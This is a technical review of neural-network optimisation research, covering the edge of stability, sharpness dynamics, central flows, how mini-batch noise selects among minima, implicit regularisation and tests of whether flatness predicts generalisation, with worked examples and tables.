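Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If λ = 20 and η = 0.09, this factor is −0.8, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten steps. If η = 0.11 instead, the factor is −1.2, and x grows about sixfold in ten steps. The boundary between shrinking and growing oscillations is a factor of −1, which occurs when λ = 2/η.

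For a quadratic loss with many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η is enough to make gradient descent diverge. Standard momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, raises this limit to 3.8/η when the fraction is 0.9.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that successful training usually reaches this limit. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient on the whole training set at every step and so has no mini-batch noise. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it almost always kept rising, which they call progressive sharpening. It then hovered at or just above 2/η, in a regime they call the edge of stability. There, the training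 loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods.

In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so the limit was 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and the oscillation grew as it would on a quadratic. After about 215 steps the training loss spiked, but it then recovered and continued to fall, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing. They saw the same pattern in many fully connected and convolutional networks and in a transformer trained on text.

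Changing the learning rate during training shows that the limit keeps the sharpness from rising further. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 at the edge of stability, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit.

Small enough steps avoid the edge of stability, but they make training very slow. In a VGG network trained on all of CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228 along the gradient flow, the path that gradient descent follows in the limit of tiny steps. To keep training stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, training took 329 steps.

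With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, as the network becomes confident. It rises less for easy tasks and shallow networks. The value 2/η applies only to full-batch training. Mini-batch noise usually keeps the sharpness below 2/η, and the sharpness may not settle at any fixed value.

### Why training survives there

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so a growing oscillation never reaches a flatter region. The curvature of a neural network's loss varies, and a loss with two variables is enough to show why this matters:

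L(x, s) = ½sx² − εs

This is a simplified form of an example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*. It describes a valley whose floor is the line x = 0, where the curvature across the valley is s. If ε is a small positive number, the loss along the floor falls as s grows, so gradient descent moves towards the steeper part of the valley. One step gives

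x_new = (1 − ηs)x
s_new = s + η(ε − ½x²)

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the limit on s is 20. While x is small, s rises by about 0.002 per step. Once s passes 20, x oscillates with growing size. When |x| exceeds 0.2, the bracket in the second equation turns negative and s starts to fall. Eventually s drops below 20, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle starts again.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same thing happens for losses in general. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the top eigenvector, x the displacement along it and S the sharpness. A Taylor expansion of the loss to third order gives the gradient at the displaced point:

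∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The second term changes sign with x and causes the oscillation. The third term depends on x², so it pushes the same way on both sides of the valley. ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest, so a descent step that includes this term lowers the sharpness. Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilisation.

The sharpness starts to fall once x² exceeds 2α/β. Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. In the example, α is ε and β is 1. Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent stays close to the path it would take if it minimised the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their analysis explains why the sharpness stops rising, but it assumes without explanation that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue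 has reached the limit.

### The central flow

In practice several eigenvalues often reach the limit together, and the oscillations along their eigenvectors interact in complicated and often chaotic ways. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by averaging over the oscillations. In the Taylor expansion above, the average of x is zero, so the second term disappears. The average of x², written σ², doesn't. The centre of the oscillation therefore follows

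dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

This is the central flow for one oscillating direction. The only value of σ² that keeps the sharpness at 2/η is 2α/β. In the two-variable example, this value is 0.04, so the typical displacement is 0.2. The resulting path follows the gradient with its component along ∇S removed. With several oscillating directions, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

The averaging argument is informal, but its predictions are accurate. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the central flow stayed close to the actual weights after the sharpness reached its limit, while the gradient flow moved away from them. The predicted σ² also matched the measured size of the oscillations. The theory also explains why the loss curve is uneven. The loss along the central flow falls steadily, but the oscillations add ½Sσ² to the average loss, an amount equal to σ²/η at the edge of stability.

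The weakness of the derivation is that the cap on the sharpness is an observation put in by hand. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, removes this assumption by tracking the centre, direction and size of the oscillation with three linked equations. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, and the size x obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The equations then make the sharpness settle near 2/η. Edge Flow also reproduces the first overshoot of the sharpness and the accompanying loss spikes, both of which the central flow averages away. In its coarsest form, it takes about three times as much compute as gradient descent.

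Berthier studies when the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent. He writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a valley with steep walls and εh is a gentle slope along its floor. The weights cross the valley at every step, a cycle of self-stabilisation takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these three timescales are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε goes to zero, gradient descent approaches the central flow. Berthier presents the derivation as a formal calculation, not a rigorous proof. It also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, which fails for some artificial losses.

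Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, start from a function of two successive settings of the weights:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/2η

Setting the function's derivative with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), a descent step from w to w′. Setting the derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives a step from w′ back to w. Both conditions hold only if gradient descent stays at one point or alternates forever between the two. From this function, Regis and Chewi derive the central flow and also the rod flow, an earlier model that treats two successive settings of the weights as the ends of a moving rod. The two models are compatible, but the rod flow keeps more detail because it averages only over the crossings of the valley, while the central flow also averages over the cycles of self-stabilisation. The same approach yields versions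 for momentum and for Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

### Opposing signals in the training data

None of these models includes the training examples. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, looked for the examples causing the oscillation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on each image. At a given step, they selected the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and sorted them by eye into groups with a common feature.

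The groups came in pairs. In one pair, all the images had a bright blue sky, but one group showed planes and the other showed something else. In another, cars and trucks both had prominent wheels and headlights. The two groups in a pair share a feature that strongly affects the network's output, but the network has to use that feature in opposite ways to lower the loss on each group. For example, a weight change that makes "plane" more likely whenever there is sky lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the other images.

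During training, the losses of the paired groups alternated. One step raised the probability of "plane" for all images with sky, and the next lowered it. The swings grew until the overall training loss spiked. Images in the groups had much larger per-example gradients than random training images, and their individual losses had much more curvature along the top eigenvector of the full Hessian.

A network with a single weight c shows how this can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a feature has the value 10 in both groups, the output is 10c, and the targets are 1 for one group and −1 for the other. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients at c = 0 are −10 and 10, which cancel, but the curvature is 100 for both groups. At c = 0.05 the losses are 0.125 and 1.125, and at c = −0.05 they are swapped. If the two groups together make up 1% of the training set, oscillating between these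 two values of c raises the average loss by only 0.00125 compared with staying at c = 0.

Rosenfeld and Risteski propose the following account. At first, a network has no features that distinguish planes from birds, but it responds to the colour of the sky. The quickest way to lower the loss is to predict the share of planes among images with sky, which puts the weights in a narrow valley between the two groups. As the network learns better features, its later layers amplify the signals they receive, including the one from the sky. Small changes in how the network uses the sky then have larger effects, so the valley gets steeper. Once the sharpness passes the stability limit, the weights oscillate across the valley until the network relies less on the sky or jumps to a different region of the loss landscape.

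They tested this by giving the network a plain sky-coloured image. The network's class probabilities first settled and then oscillated, mainly between "plane" and the other classes. Its features for this image grew quickly at first and then slowly shrank. In a VGG-11 trained with a learning rate too small for oscillation, the corresponding features kept growing. This suggests that oscillation reduces the network's reliance on such signals.

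Similar pairs appeared in GPT-2, where a colon may be followed by either a new line or the word "the". When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained image networks with mini-batches, the paired losses still moved in opposite directions, though not at every step.

They also analysed a simplified network, f = c(b·x + b₀·x₀), in which x holds the useful features and x₀ is an opposing signal that is present in only a few examples. Apart from a constant, the loss is

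L = ½‖cb − β‖² + ½αc²‖b₀‖²

where β is the correct weighting of the useful features and α is the strength of the opposing signal. The best the network can do is to ignore the signal by setting b₀ to zero. But the curvature with respect to b₀ is αc², and c grows as the network fits a large β. The network thus becomes more sensitive to changes in weights that it has already learned to keep near zero.

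Rosenfeld and Risteski prove that if α is large enough, the sharpness first falls and then rises to at least ⅝‖β‖α. With ‖β‖ = 16, this lower bound is 10α, whereas the sharpness at the start is at most 3α. The loss also leads to self-stabilisation. If b₀ oscillates, the derivative of the loss with respect to c gains the term αc‖b₀‖², so gradient descent reduces c, which lowers the curvature.

Rosenfeld and Risteski acknowledge that their claim that opposing signals directly cause the edge of stability is a conjecture. Part of their evidence follows from how they chose the images. At the edge of stability, most of each step lies along the steepest directions, so the images whose loss changes most will tend to have long gradients along these directions, with opposite signs depending on whether the loss rises or falls. The method doesn't guarantee that the images will share a recognisable feature,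 so the finding that they do is more informative, although it relies on sorting the images by eye.

The sharpness can also rise without opposing examples. When the two-weight network f(x) = abx is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, starting from a = b = ½, the sharpness falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and then rises to 2 at the minimum.

### Other explanations for the rise

If the target in that example is 100 instead of 1, the weights end at (10, 10), where the sharpness is 200. With three equal weights in a chain, the sharpness is about 1,390. With a single weight, it is 1 whatever the target. So the final curvature depends on how far the output has to move and on the number of layers.

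Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, extend this idea to real data with a linear network that has one unit in each hidden layer. They define the difficulty of a dataset as

Q = Σ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

where σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of training inputs and dᵢ are the components of the labels along the matching directions. Q is the squared length of the shortest weight vector with which a plain linear model could fit all the labels. It is large when the labels depend on directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

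For two layers of equal size and n examples, the sharpness at a minimum is at least

(σ₁²√Q + d₁²/√Q)/n

With the single example x = 1, y = 100, Q is 10,000 and the formula gives 200, as above.

Q depends only on the data and increases with the number of examples. This fits an earlier observation by Cohen, Kaur and colleagues that larger training sets lead to more sharpening. The simple network also reproduced the effects of depth and batch size, and Q helped predict the amount of sharpening in larger, nonlinear networks. Yoo and colleagues criticise the work on opposing signals for not measuring how the degree of sharpening depends on the data.

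In their simple network, the sharpness at which the sudden drop begins also depends on the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and with high precision the loss can blow up. Edge Flow suggests that this happens because rounding errors can start the oscillation. When these errors are smaller, the oscillation takes longer to become large enough to lower the sharpness, which keeps rising in the meantime.

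Lowell and Kastner (2024), in *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, examined how a network's layers work together. If two layers each stretch one direction by a factor of 10 and leave another unchanged, the combined stretch is at most 10 when the stretched directions are perpendicular, but 100 when they coincide. They trained six-layer networks on images, heart recordings and text, using a method that follows the gradient flow so that the edge of stability would not interfere. They then split the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix into several factors.

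The sharpness rose by up to 5.45 times. The factor for alignment between layers rose by up to 28.97 times, and no other factor rose by more than 3.93 times. The factor that measures how much different examples share steep directions never doubled. The rise in sharpness therefore came mainly from longer output gradients on individual examples, and much less from closer alignment between the gradients of different inputs. The peak alignment between layers also increased with the size of the dataset. For CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the fitted curve implies an increase of about 40% for each doubling of the data.

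A decomposition like this only identifies which factor grew, so it does not establish the cause claimed in the title. It also does not explain why training aligns the layers, and the experiments covered only fully connected networks of one size.

These explanations can all be true at once. Difficult data may require the layers to grow or align more closely, while opposing signals may determine the directions in which the loss becomes steep. But no general theory predicts the rise in curvature in realistic networks, and Cohen and colleagues still call progressive sharpening "theoretically unexplained" in their central flow paper.

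### Training in the steepest directions

The Hessian has a few outlier eigenvalues, often about as many as there are classes. Gur-Ari and colleagues observed in 2018 that, in networks trained with SGD, most of the gradient lies in the span of the corresponding eigenvectors. This seems to suggest that one could train a network by moving its weights only in these directions.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) trained three small networks, on handwritten digits, photographs and sentences, until on average more than 95% of the gradient's length lay in the top subspace, the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors. From then on they kept only the part of each update inside this subspace, which they recomputed at every step. The training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slightly. When they instead removed this part, the loss fell as fast as with ordinary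 SGD. The photograph classifier had reached only about 53% training accuracy at the time of the switch, so its accuracy could still improve considerably.

A large part of the gradient can be of little use when the loss has one steep and one flat direction. For example, L = ½(1000x² + y²) has gradient (10, 0.5) at the point (0.01, 0.5), so the x component is 99.9% of the gradient's length. But the x term contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while the y term contributes 0.125, so moving along x can reduce the loss by at most 0.05.

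Song and colleagues found two ways that the weights get pushed off the valley floor. With small learning rates, mini-batch noise pushes them off. In their example, L is the average of two losses, L + 100xy and L − 100xy. On the valley floor at (0, 0.5), the gradients of these losses are (50, 0.5) and (−50, 0.5), which are opposite along the steep direction and equal along the flat one. A step on either loss moves the weights up one wall of the valley, where the full gradient points mostly back towards the floor. In a real network, the gradient left the top subspace almost as soon as the researchers switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, and returned when they switched back.

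At the edge of stability, full-batch gradients also lie mostly in the top subspace, but there the cause is oscillation. The component along the top eigenvector, xSu, changes sign at every step, so successive steps nearly cancel along that direction. The smaller component along the valley floor keeps its direction, so its effect accumulates.

Momentum makes this difference visible. With a momentum of 0.9, a steady gradient builds up to 10 times its usual effect, while one that alternates in sign is reduced to about half. Song and colleagues measured how far the weights moved relative to the gradient in each part of the space, averaged over the first 1,000 steps of training a transformer:

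| Optimiser (full-batch) | Effective learning rate in the top subspace | Effective learning rate in all other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

The optimisers with higher values in the last column also lowered the training loss faster.

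Updates in the top subspace do little to lower the loss, but they affect the curvature. When Song and colleagues removed them from SGD, the sharpness rose faster than in ordinary training, and when they kept only these updates, it fell. Self-stabilisation predicts both results, because movement back and forth across the valley pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

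## How mini-batch noise selects among minima

Full-batch gradient descent and SGD lower the same training loss but often end at different minima. They differ only in SGD's noise, which comes from disagreement between the examples' gradients. The covariance of this noise is the gradient covariance, C, divided by the batch size, B. The trace of C is the average squared length of the per-example gradients multiplied by 1 − α, where α is their coherence. Opposing gradients therefore produce the most noise, because they cancel in the full gradient but not in a step on a single example.

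### Why the noise resembles the Hessian

For the squared loss, a per-example gradient is the residual rᵢ times the output gradient gᵢ. In *The alignment property of SGD noise*, Wu, Wang and Su (2022) start from a rough approximation that holds near a good fit:

C ≈ (1/n) Σ rᵢ²gᵢgᵢᵀ ≈ 2L · (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The left-hand approximation drops the term that C subtracts, the outer product of the full gradient with itself, which is small near a minimum. The right-hand approximation replaces each squared residual with the average, 2L, which assumes that the size of an example's residual is unrelated to its output gradient. The result is the Gauss-Newton matrix times twice the loss, so the noise is strongest in the steep directions and weakens as the loss falls.

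The second assumption is easy to break. Suppose two examples have output gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) and residuals 0 and 1. The loss is ¼ and the Gauss-Newton matrix has curvature ½ in both directions, so the formula predicts a noise variance of ¼ in both. The actual variance is ¼ along the second axis and zero along the first, because the network already fits the only example whose output depends on the first weight.

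Wu, Wang and Su accept that the formula can't hold in general, and instead use a weaker measure of how much of the noise lies in steep directions, relative to the loss. This measure is 1 when the formula is exact and ½ in the example above. Their results only need it to stay above some positive constant. In convolutional networks, the measure fell from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of weights grew more than a hundredfold.

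For cross-entropy, the usual argument uses the Fisher matrix, as in *Stochastic learning flow* (2026). It requires the predicted probabilities to match the real frequencies of the labels, which they don't in a network that fits every training label.

Zhang and colleagues investigated why the noise grows faster than the curvature with this loss. Examples whose individual losses have the highest curvature also tend to align with the high-curvature directions of the full Hessian. Because the noise depends on squared curvature, these examples contribute more to the noise than to the Hessian. When Zhang and colleagues gave every example the same top eigenvalue, the noise became roughly proportional to the curvature. This made little difference for the squared loss, where the noise was already proportional to the curvature.

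Proportionality has been proved for particular models, such as the one in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026). *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) treats it as an empirical observation for neural networks in general.

### Minima that repel SGD

At an interpolating minimum every per-example gradient is zero, so SGD has no noise there and would never leave. But it has to get there first, and that depends on what happens to small displacements nearby. If δ is the displacement from the minimum, the residual on example i is about gᵢ·δ, and a step on that example gives

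δ_new = δ − η(gᵢ·δ)gᵢ

This is the linearised form of SGD. A minimum is linearly stable if the average squared length of δ stays bounded. With a single weight, the step multiplies the distance x from the minimum by 1 − ηaᵢ, where aᵢ is the curvature of the loss on example i. Averaged over a random choice of example, each step multiplies x² by

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²

where a is the mean curvature and s is the standard deviation of the curvature across examples. Full-batch descent has only the first term, so it isn't affected by how the examples share the curvature.

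Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, illustrate this with two examples and one weight. Both losses are x² near the minimum at 0. Near the minimum at 1, they are 0.1(x − 1)² and 1.9(x − 1)². With a learning rate of 0.7, the two minima compare as follows:

| | Minimum at 0 | Minimum at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature on the two examples | 2 and 2 | 0.2 and 3.8 |
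| Mean curvature | 2 | 2 |
| Full-batch step multiplies the distance by | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Single-example step multiplies the distance by | −0.4 for either | 0.86 or −1.66 |
| SGD multiplies the mean squared distance by | 0.16 | 1.75 |

Full-batch descent converges to whichever minimum is nearer. When SGD started 0.00001 away from the minimum at 1, it moved away and settled at 0. Full-batch descent is stable at learning rates up to 1 at both minima, but SGD is stable only up to about 0.55 at the uneven one.

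The mean squared distance from the minimum can overstate instability, because a few runs that end up very far away can dominate it. If half the steps multiply the displacement from the minimum by 0.5 and the other half by −1.4, the mean squared distance grows by about 10% per step. But a typical pair of steps multiplies the distance by 0.7, so almost every run converges. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore uses a different exponent, which with one weight is the average logarithm of the multiplier's absolute value. SGD is stable if this exponent is negative. In the table's example, the two criteria nearly agree, with limits of 0.55 and 0.56 on the learning rate.

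With many weights, the role of s goes to what Wu, Ma and E call non-uniformity, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the average squared per-example Hessian minus H². For small batches, their conditions are roughly

sharpness ≤ 2/η and non-uniformity ≤ √B/η

A higher learning rate tightens both limits, while a smaller batch tightens only the limit on non-uniformity.

They tested this on networks trained on 1,000 images with the squared loss. In one set of runs with η = 0.01, non-uniformity was about 350 after full-batch training but only about 100 with batches of 4, for which the limit is 200. Sharpness also fell with smaller batches. The conditions don't require this, but sharpness was roughly proportional to non-uniformity in these networks, so limiting non-uniformity also limited sharpness.

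In another experiment, full-batch descent with η = 0.1 reached a minimum with sharpness 19.7, just below the limit of 20, and non-uniformity 45.2. The limits on non-uniformity are 10 for single examples and 20 for batches of 4. When Wu, Ma and E switched to SGD with these batch sizes, the weights left the minimum, as predicted. When they added 200 randomly labelled images to the training set, full-batch descent found a minimum with non-uniformity 51.7, and SGD with batches of 100 stayed there, since the limit for that batch size is about 100. The theory predicts escape well, but on the clean data the escape raised test accuracy only from 80.04% to 80.73% with single examples, and to 80.40% with batches of 4.

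### A limit on the Hessian trace

Wu and Su (2023) prove a simpler limit in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. When SGD uses one example per step and the squared loss, a linearly stable interpolating minimum has a Hessian trace of at most 2/η.

A short calculation shows why. Displace every weight by an independent random amount with variance 1, then take one step on a random example. The expected squared distance from the minimum changes by

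η² · mean of ‖gᵢ‖⁴ − 2η · mean of ‖gᵢ‖²

At a stable minimum this can't be positive. The trace is the mean of ‖gᵢ‖², and its square is at most the mean of ‖gᵢ‖⁴, so the trace can't exceed 2/η. If some output gradients are much longer than others, the limit on the trace is stricter.

Full-batch descent restricts only the largest eigenvalue. With η = 0.1, it can settle at a minimum with a thousand eigenvalues of 1. Single-example SGD can't settle there, because it limits the trace to 20 and the trace at this minimum is 1,000. For larger batches, Wu, Wang and Su derive a limit of about √B/η on the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, provided that the noise is well aligned with the curvature. Neither the trace limit nor this one grows with the number of weights.

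Wu and Su show that stability gives SGD an advantage over full-batch descent in diagonal linear networks, which are linear models that build each input's coefficient from its own few weights. In these networks, the sharpness behaves like the largest coefficient, and the trace like the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. When there are many inputs, capping the sum helps prevent overfitting, but capping the largest coefficient does little. Wu and Su also prove that stable minima generalise well in ReLU networks with two layers of weights, but this guarantee covers both methods.

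### Higher moments and a generalisation bound

Ma and Ying extend the stability analysis from squares to higher powers of the displacement. If a minimum is linearly stable to order k, then for every weight j

(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢⱼ^(2k) ≤ 2^k B^(k−1) / η^k

where gᵢⱼ is the entry for weight j in the output gradient on example i. Higher orders restrict unusual examples more tightly. Take 1,000 examples, η = 0.1 and B = 1, and suppose only one example has a non-zero gradient for some weight. The limit on that entry is 141 for k = 1, 25 for k = 2 and about 9 for k = 5.

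Together with the inequality between the input gradient and the first-layer weight gradient, this leads to their main result, an upper limit on the mean squared error on new data:

error ≲ n^(1/k) δ² + εM²

- n is the number of training examples, and k is the order of stability.
- δ is a distance chosen so that most new inputs have a training input at least that close.
- ε is the probability that a new input has no training input within δ.
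- M is an upper limit on the size of the network's outputs and of the correct answers.

A new input within δ of a training input has an error of at most δ times a slope, so the bound on its squared error grows as δ². The moment condition restricts only an average over training examples, so the slope near the worst one can grow with n, which gives the factor n^(1/k). The error on the remaining inputs is at most 2M, so they contribute at most 4εM². The sign ≲ omits constants that depend on the learning rate, the batch size, the number of weights, the first-layer weights and the slope of the target function.

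The bound depends mostly on the covering assumption. If the data fill a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance to the nearest training input shrinks as n^(−1/d), so the first term changes as n^(1/k − 2/d). This term shrinks only if d < 2k, though Ma and Ying state the stricter condition d < k. With d = 10 and k = 2, the bound gets worse as the data grow. With d = 10 and k = 10, it improves, but halving the first term takes 1,024 times as much data. Even with unlimited k, halving it takes 32 times as much.

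A large k is also a strong assumption about training. In the two-example problem with η = 0.54, steps near the uneven minimum multiply the distance by 0.89 or −1.05. The mean squared distance shrinks and typical runs converge, but the average 20th power of the distance grows by 43% per step. SGD can therefore reach a minimum that isn't stable to the order the bound needs. Wu and Su also object that Ma and Ying's limit on the trace grows in proportion to the number of weights, and that a guarantee based on smoothness can't explain why networks do well on high-dimensional data.

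### The bias of finite steps

Stability determines which minima SGD can stay at, but many minima may qualify. Another theory concerns the path to them. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compare a full-batch step with the gradient flow. Over a time η, the flow moves the weights by

−η∇L + ½η²H∇L

up to smaller terms. A gradient descent step has no second term, so relative to the flow it moves the weights by an extra −½η²H∇L. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, gradient descent closely follows the flow of a modified loss:

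L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The step is still −η∇L. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty appears only in comparison with the continuous path.

Barrett and Dherin illustrate the penalty with the two-weight network f(x) = abx. With x = y = 1, the penalty is ½η(a² + b²)L, so it favours the flatter part of the valley. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²r², where r is the residual. The weights therefore get slightly more balanced at every step until they fit the example, at which point r is zero and the effect stops. For the same reason, the penalty can't push gradient descent out of a minimum.

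Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the analysis to mini-batches. They assume that SGD uses each example once per pass through the data and average over the order of the batches. Take two batches with losses L₁ and L₂. If SGD steps on L₁ first, the gradient of L₂ has already changed by about −ηH₂∇L₁ when its turn comes. Averaged over both orders, the two steps equal one full-batch step of size 2η plus

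½η² ∇(∇L₁·∇L₂)

This extra term moves the weights towards settings where the two batches' gradients agree more. With many small batches, the average path of SGD follows the flow of

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) tr C

Mini-batches add a penalty on the spread of the per-example gradients, with a strength that depends on η/B. If the covariance C of these gradients is about 2L times the Hessian H, where L is the loss, the penalty is about (η/2B)·L·tr H. It pushes SGD towards a low Hessian trace as the loss falls, but this effect weakens as the loss approaches zero.

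Smith and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding the penalty explicitly to the loss of a convolutional network. Without the explicit penalty, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy, but with it, the same learning rate was best for both. The best strength for the explicit penalty equaled the best learning rate without it, as the theory predicts. In another test, they took 16 small steps on each batch before moving to the next, which weakens the implicit penalty. Test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, although the network received 16 times as many updates.

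These experiments are more convincing than the derivation, which assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per pass is small. With 50,000 images, batches of 32 and the best learning rate of 1/64, that product is about 24. Smith and colleagues call the approximation "extreme" and note that it leaves out the oscillations of training near instability. Wu and Su add that the analysis holds only for a limited time, whereas which minimum training reaches depends on long-run behaviour.

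### When less noise means more curvature

The bias doesn't fade if the labels are noisy. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, add fresh random noise to the labels at every step. Near zero training error, SGD then acts as if it penalised the sum of the squared lengths of the output gradients. For a network with a single output, this sum is n times the Hessian trace.

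The same happens in the two-weight network. When training starts from (2, ½), with η = 0.1 and label noise of standard deviation 0.5, the residual never settles at zero, so a² − b² keeps shrinking and halves within about 280 steps. The weights drift along the valley until they are close to (1, 1), its flattest point.

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* shows that this result depends on the noise being the same for every output. The paper studies linear networks of any depth whose labels contain noise that the network can't fit. It assumes, without solving the dynamics of SGD, that for very small learning rates SGD ends at the minimum of the loss with the smallest mean squared per-example gradient, as the modified loss suggests. At a minimum the residuals are the label noise, so this quantity weights each output's gradients by the variance of that output's noise, whereas the Hessian trace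 weights all outputs equally.

Consider a network with two layers of weights whose two outputs should copy its two inputs, which are uncorrelated with variance 1. Hidden unit k receives input k with weight 1/pₖ and passes it to output k with weight pₖ, and all other weights are zero. Every choice of p₁ and p₂ computes the same function. The Hessian trace is 2(p₁² + 1/p₁² + p₂² + 1/p₂²), which is lowest, at 8, when both are 1. If the label noise has standard deviation 1 on the first output and σ on the second, the theory gives:

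| σ | p₁ | p₂ | Hessian trace | Mean squared gradient | Mean squared gradient at the flattest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.84 | 18.7 | 313 | 404 |
| 100 | 8.41 | 0.84 | 146 | 28,600 | 40,000 |

The weight from the first hidden unit to the noisy output is zero, but its gradient is the noise times that unit's activation, so the gradient fluctuates less if the activation shrinks. The weight from this unit to the quiet output then has to grow to keep the function the same, which adds a lot of curvature but little noise.

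In general, the minimum with the smallest fluctuations is also the flattest only if the label noise is isotropic, meaning uncorrelated and equally strong in all outputs. Otherwise, the trace of the Hessian at that minimum grows at least as fast as √κ and at most as fast as κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the noise covariance. If κ is large enough, SGD can end at an arbitrarily sharp minimum even though flat ones fit equally well.

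The final trace doesn't depend on where training starts. A network that starts in a flat region gets sharper and one that starts in a sharp region gets flatter, so a rise or fall in curvature during training doesn't by itself show a bias toward sharp or flat minima. This noise-driven sharpening differs from progressive sharpening, which happens without mini-batch noise. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch descent stopped the noise-driven sharpening. More unequal label noise also led to a higher trace in nonlinear networks, including transformers. The paper suggests that language models might sharpen for this reason, because some words are much easier to predict than others.

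The model lets the learning rate go to zero, so it leaves out the stability limits. At realistic learning rates, SGD may be unable to stay at the sharp minima that have the smallest fluctuations. The two theories are compatible, because stability can rule out some minima while the bias towards small fluctuations selects among the rest. Both favour short output gradients, and hence a low trace, when there is a single output and the residuals are unrelated to the inputs, but only the stability limit does so when there are several outputs and unequal noise.

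## Tests of whether flatness predicts generalisation

Huang and Deng call the link between flatness and generalisation a "widely discussed heuristic". People use it to make three claims. The weakest is only that flatter networks tend to generalise better. A stronger claim is that flatness causes the better generalisation, so making a network flatter should improve it. The third is that flatness is a practical rule for choosing the best of several trained networks. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

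### Large and small batches

Keskar and colleagues varied only the batch size. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. They used five random starts for each and continued until the loss stopped falling. They measured sharpness by the worst rise in loss when each weight can change by up to 0.1% of its size plus 0.001:

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
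|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, recorded speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

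In every row, the flatter network has the higher test accuracy, but the difference in sharpness poorly predicts how much accuracy is lost. Large batches made the digit network about 170 times sharper and lowered its test accuracy by 0.22 percentage points, whereas they made the shallow CIFAR-100 network only 9 times sharper and lowered its test accuracy by 3.13 points. Keskar and colleagues also found that data augmentation, adversarial training and a more cautious training method recovered some of the accuracy lost to large batches, although the minima stayed relatively sharp.

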